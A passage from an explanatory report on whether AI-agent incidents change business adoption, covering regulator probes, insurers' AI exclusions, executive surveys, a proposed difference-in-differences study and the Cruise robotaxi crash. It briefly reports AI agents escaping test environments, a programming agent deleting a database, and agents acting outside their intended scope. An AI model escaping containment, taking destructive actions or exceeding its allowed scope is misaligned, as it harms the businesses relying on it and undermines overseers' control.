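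Customers can make a company explain how it uses agents, even if its own managers are not worried. A supermarket might ask a distributor in its yearly supplier questionnaire whether an agent can see the supermarket's orders, and the distributor has to answer. The distributor can put similar pressure on its vendor through procurement terms, such as prompt notice of incidents, access to logs and no change to approval settings without consent. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), a survey of large American companies, found that 75% of leaders named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. The survey does not show how many put this preference into a contract.

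Official investigations are slower. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that Anthropic expected it might face costs and changes to how it designs its models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts the tests in which agents escaped outside the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*.

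Both authorities are looking at developers, so the result would affect the distributor through its vendor, just as a shutdown order under the American bill described earlier would.

### Insurers moved before the summer's incidents

Insurance is the best-documented channel through which serious incidents change the adoption of AI. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them.

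| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, the CG 40 47 exclusion defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code. This definition covers the language model in nearly every current agent. The exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" the technology, and Lyons expects disputes over how broadly to read those words.

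For the distributor, the exclusion would probably not affect a loss from a forged invoice, because general liability insurance covers harm to other people, not the company's own lost money. It could matter if the agent wrote handling instructions for a cleaning chemical and a customer's employee got burned. Losses from fraud or a deleted database belong under crime or cyber policies, which are also changing. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing AI cover separately in cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies, which can leave some losses uncovered by any policy.

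Insurers have quickly adopted AI exclusions. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. S&P Global reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have made similar requests. In 2025, Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies (Carrier Management, 2026).

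Insurers seem to have acted mainly because they have little loss history to price from and fear that one fault could cause thousands of claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated inspection system that passes an entire defective production run. ISO's forms came out three months before the PocketOS deletion and six months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their escapes, so the dates do not fit a reaction to rogue agents. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date".

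The summer's incidents may still have encouraged more insurers to use the forms. The effect on adoption depends on how companies respond. Those that lose cover can restrict the agent or bear the risk themselves. Others may be able to keep cover by paying more, as Carrier Management quotes a prediction that some insurers will charge an additional premium instead of excluding the risk. These insurers would probably ask for much the same evidence as an auditor.

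### KPMG's count of companies with agents

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI, surveys American executives every quarter at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. The figures for the first three quarters in the table come from its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), and the rest come from later releases.

| Quarter | Reported share | What KPMG counted |
|---|---|---|
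| Q1 2025 | 11% | Had deployed agents |
| Q2 2025 | 33% | Had deployed agents |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | Had "deployed at least some agents" |
| Q4 2025 | 26% | Agent deployment; KPMG says leaders now define an agent more strictly |
| Q1 2026 | 54% | Scaling agents, orchestrating several, or developing multi-agent systems |
| Q2 2026 | 53% | The same three groups |
| Q3 2026 | 62% | "Building, testing, or deploying" agents |

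The fall from 42% to 26% more likely reflects a change in who answered, or in what they called an agent, than companies removing their agents. KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) gives a sample of 130 for the third quarter, and the next release gives the same number, although its data tables total 305 answers. A gap of 16 points between two random samples of 130 would be too large to put down to chance. But if the companies were comparable, well over a third of those with agents would have had to remove them within three months, and other companies would surely have noticed so many withdrawals.

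KPMG's explanation is that leading companies were "professionalizing" their agents rather than pulling back. This may be right, but KPMG sells help with this work, so the explanation also serves its interests. It does not cite incidents at other companies among its reasons.

The 2026 figures also have problems. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), published in March, put the share of companies scaling or deploying agents at 40%. The June edition, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), gave 33% for the same group in the same quarter. KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) also dates the 2025 figures to 2024. The latest figure is labelled as including companies that are testing agents, but another 35% of companies were piloting them in June, so a category that included all of these companies should have come to nearly 90%.

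The rise to 62% is still hard to reconcile with a general retreat, because KPMG published it in September, after the first disclosures of escaped agents. KPMG also reported that the share of leaders confident they could manage AI risks at scale rose from 57% to 73% over the same quarter. The share of companies that had defined high-risk cases in which agents may not decide alone was 49%, up from 43% in the first quarter, but with samples of about 200, that difference could be chance.

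### Trust, and what people mean by it

Other surveys cover trust or control. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on one conducted for the software company SAS. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, covers one by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. The consulting firm McKinsey ran its own survey for *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes one by the research company Vanson Bourne.

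| Survey | Who paid | Date | Sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | SAS | Published September 2026 | 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries | Nearly 90% say agents play some role in decisions; 66% trust agentic AI |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | Workato and Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders | 6% fully trust agents to run core processes alone; 43% trust them only with limited or routine tasks |
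| McKinsey | McKinsey | December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organisations | About 8% report an AI incident; nearly two-thirds name security and risk as the top barrier to scaling agents |
| Vanson Bourne | Not stated; the head of the IT consultancy Avanade comments on the results | Published November 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue over $500 million | More than half say their AI can act without routine review; 87% want better approval and control |

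The first two rows measure different kinds of trust, so they don't show a rise from 6% to 66%. The Harvard figure is for full trust in agents that run a company's core processes on their own, and the SAS figure is for trust in agents generally. The finance director could truthfully say that she trusts the invoice agent but would never let it run the accounts department. The published accounts paraphrase both questions, so it is unclear what respondents thought they were agreeing to.

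The most common reason managers gave for overriding AI in the SAS survey was that the system had not explained its answer well enough. They cited this more than twice as often as a wrong answer. This suggests some demand for traceability, although a fluent explanation could satisfy these managers even if it were untrue.

McKinsey's survey covers incidents more directly. The share of organisations reporting one, 8%, had barely changed from the year before, but confidence in how organisations respond had fallen. Almost 60% of those with incidents rated their response as "satisfactory" or worse. Eight per cent of 500 is only about 40 organisations, so the 60% figure is based on roughly two dozen answers, some of which were "satisfactory". McKinsey also finished the survey months before the 2026 incidents described earlier.

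In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87% of respondents said AI projects need quicker authorisation, and the same share said controls need to improve. Nine in ten of those who wanted quicker authorisation also wanted better controls. Managers who feel pressure for both seem more likely to add an automated check than to stop using agents.

### Evidence that companies changed their plans

The closest thing to a before-and-after measure comes from VentureBeat, a technology news site that surveys its readers and panel members. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares answers from July and August 2026 at organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% to 56%. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20%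 to 42%.

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July and Anthropic began its disclosures on 30 July, so the timing is consistent with the incidents causing the fall. Plumb avoids naming a cause, with good reason. The two groups were separate and chose to take part. August's had more people with the final say over AI purchases, but that does not explain the fall, because the share among those people dropped even further, from 88% to 61%. VentureBeat's June survey, as reposted by Machine Learning Times, put the figure at two-thirds, possibly on a different base. A rise and then a steep fall within three months could easily come from differences in who answered. Plans also made up nearly half of August's 56%, and they are easier to drop than working systems.

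Spending plans hardly changed. When VentureBeat asked which area of reliability spending would grow most, 31% of respondents chose human review in July and 30% in August. If so many companies had decided to keep people in the process, more of them might have expected to pay for reviewers.

Companies' own AI failures seem to have increased their caution less than one might expect, or even reduced it. VentureBeat's survey *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that companies that had seen an agent pass its tests and then fail customers were the most likely to remove people from the process. Renascence reports that 49% of the 108 companies in the July survey had had such a failure.

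Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, a security company, and found that 30% of agent pilots had been abandoned or paused indefinitely. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those cases. That is about 15% of all pilots. The concerns could have come from news stories, but they could as easily have come from the companies' own agents, since 65% of respondents had seen one act outside its intended scope. Meanwhile, 46% of respondents were already scaling agents across several departments.

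None of the published results show whether an incident at another organisation led a company to stop, pause or restrict its agents. Most named examples are of companies responding to their own incidents, perhaps because companies that respond to someone else's have no reason to announce it. Samsung barred employees from using generative AI on company devices in 2023 after engineers put confidential code into ChatGPT. The parcel company DPD switched off the AI part of its customer chatbot in January 2024 after it swore at a customer. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Each company restricted a particular use of AI.

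### Why the figures do not show cause

Sponsorship is the most visible weakness. Cequence sells protection against misbehaving agents, so it benefits if many companies report them, while KPMG benefits if adoption looks both inevitable and difficult. Their numbers may still be accurate, but these interests affect which questions they ask and which answers they put in the headline.

Companies that use agents more also have more incidents, which also makes survey results harder to interpret. Imagine 100 companies that each give agents 1,000 tasks and another 100 that each give them 100, with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure per task. About 63 of the heavy users will have at least one failure, compared with about ten of the light users. If the heavy users also give their agents more freedom, because they have more practice or more to gain, a survey will find that companies with failures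 are the keenest on autonomy, even if the failures influenced nobody. This may fully explain VentureBeat's surprising July result.

Anthropic disclosed its break-ins between 30 July and 9 September 2026, and its growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reports revenue of $17 billion, about 47% more than in the previous quarter, when growth was about 144%. The timing alone does not show that customers punish unsafe companies.

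Much of the slowdown in percentage growth reflects Anthropic's larger size. Those percentages imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of about $6.8 billion. Had Anthropic added the same amount in the third quarter, growth would still have fallen to 59%. It added about $5.4 billion, and several factors may explain the shortfall of about $1.4 billion. Rivals released strong new models. Anthropic was also buying expensive short-term computing capacity, so it may have had trouble serving all the demand. Some customers may have left because of the incidents, although the first disclosure came a month into the quarter, and total revenue is not enough to determine how many left.

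### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would compare AI adoption before and after news of an incident, both at companies to which the incident was clearly relevant and at similar companies to which it was not. For the PocketOS deletion, the first group might be companies that used the same programming agent with the same hosting service, and the comparison group would be companies that used other products for the same work.

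Researchers should measure what companies do, using records such as permission settings, tool calls and approval rules. For example, they could track the share of changes to live systems that an agent makes without approval.

| | Three months before | Three months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed companies | 60% | 48% | −12 points |
| Comparison companies | 58% | 54% | −4 points |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −12 − (−4) = −8 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The four-point fall at the comparison companies represents the effect of everything else that happened in those months, such as a new model or a change in the law.

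The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the incident. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed the same trend over the previous year, but this cannot prove that they would have kept doing so. A new default setting from one vendor would spoil the comparison, as Anthropic's change to auto mode in August 2026 could have done. The eight points would understate the full effect if the comparison companies also tightened their rules because they had read about PocketOS.

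Late disclosure helps test whether an incident caused a change in adoption. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January and became public only in September, so customers could not have reacted to it before then. If exposed companies began restricting their agents in the spring, something else must have been responsible.

The researchers would need perhaps 20 or 30 incidents, because following more companies after one incident would still give them only one event to study. They should choose the incidents by a rule fixed in advance, so that nobody can pick the dramatic ones. They should also record which of the five responses each company made and whether it lasted, since a two-week pause and a permanent ban would look identical on the day after the news. Vendors and hosting companies hold most of the data and may not want to share it.

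Researchers could run a cheaper experiment now by giving managers a real incident report, chosen at random from several, and asking what limits they would set for an agent. Random assignment would remove the problem of heavy users, but managers would only be reporting what they intend to do.

### Cruise, Waymo and what an incident stops

Driverless taxis have a longer history of serious incidents than agents do. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres.

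Cruise's account to the authorities was incomplete. Its staff tried to play the full video to officials over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging aloud, according to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over its crash reports and, in a separate criminal case, admitted to filing a false report.

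Cruise's incomplete disclosure clearly made things worse, because the penalties were for its reports of the crash, not for the crash itself. It is harder to say whether full disclosure would have saved the company, since the permit suspension also rested on the safety of the cars, and General Motors cited the cost of expansion and growing competition when it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

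Much of that competition came from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which kept operating in San Francisco. It provided more than 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo had accidents too. It recalled its software in February 2024 after two of its cars hit the same towed truck, and federal safety regulators opened an investigation that May. Openness alone may not explain why Waymo fared better than Cruise, since Waymo also had more experience and no crash as serious as Cruise's in that period.

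The crash therefore helped to end Cruise's service, while use of the technology grew. It also led Cruise to put human drivers on board when its cars returned to the road in 2024. Uber had similarly suspended testing after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It resumed on a smaller scale and sold its self-driving business in 2020, while other companies continued their work.

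A technology that stalls after an accident may have stalled partly for other reasons. Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States had been falling for several years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Many people blame the accident for ending the construction of nuclear plants in the United States, though France kept building them.

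So far, incidents have mostly changed particular ways of using agents. Anthropic's customers spent more in the quarter of its disclosures than in any earlier quarter, and KPMG's count rose. But Anthropic cut its test models off from the internet, and FINRA now suggests that brokers keep agents out of payment systems. The comparison with taxis has a weakness, because passengers in San Francisco could call a Waymo or an ordinary taxi when Cruise stopped. By contrast, a few companies supply the strongest AI models to thousands of businesses, so an order against one of them could stop agents at firms that had never had an incident, including the distributor.
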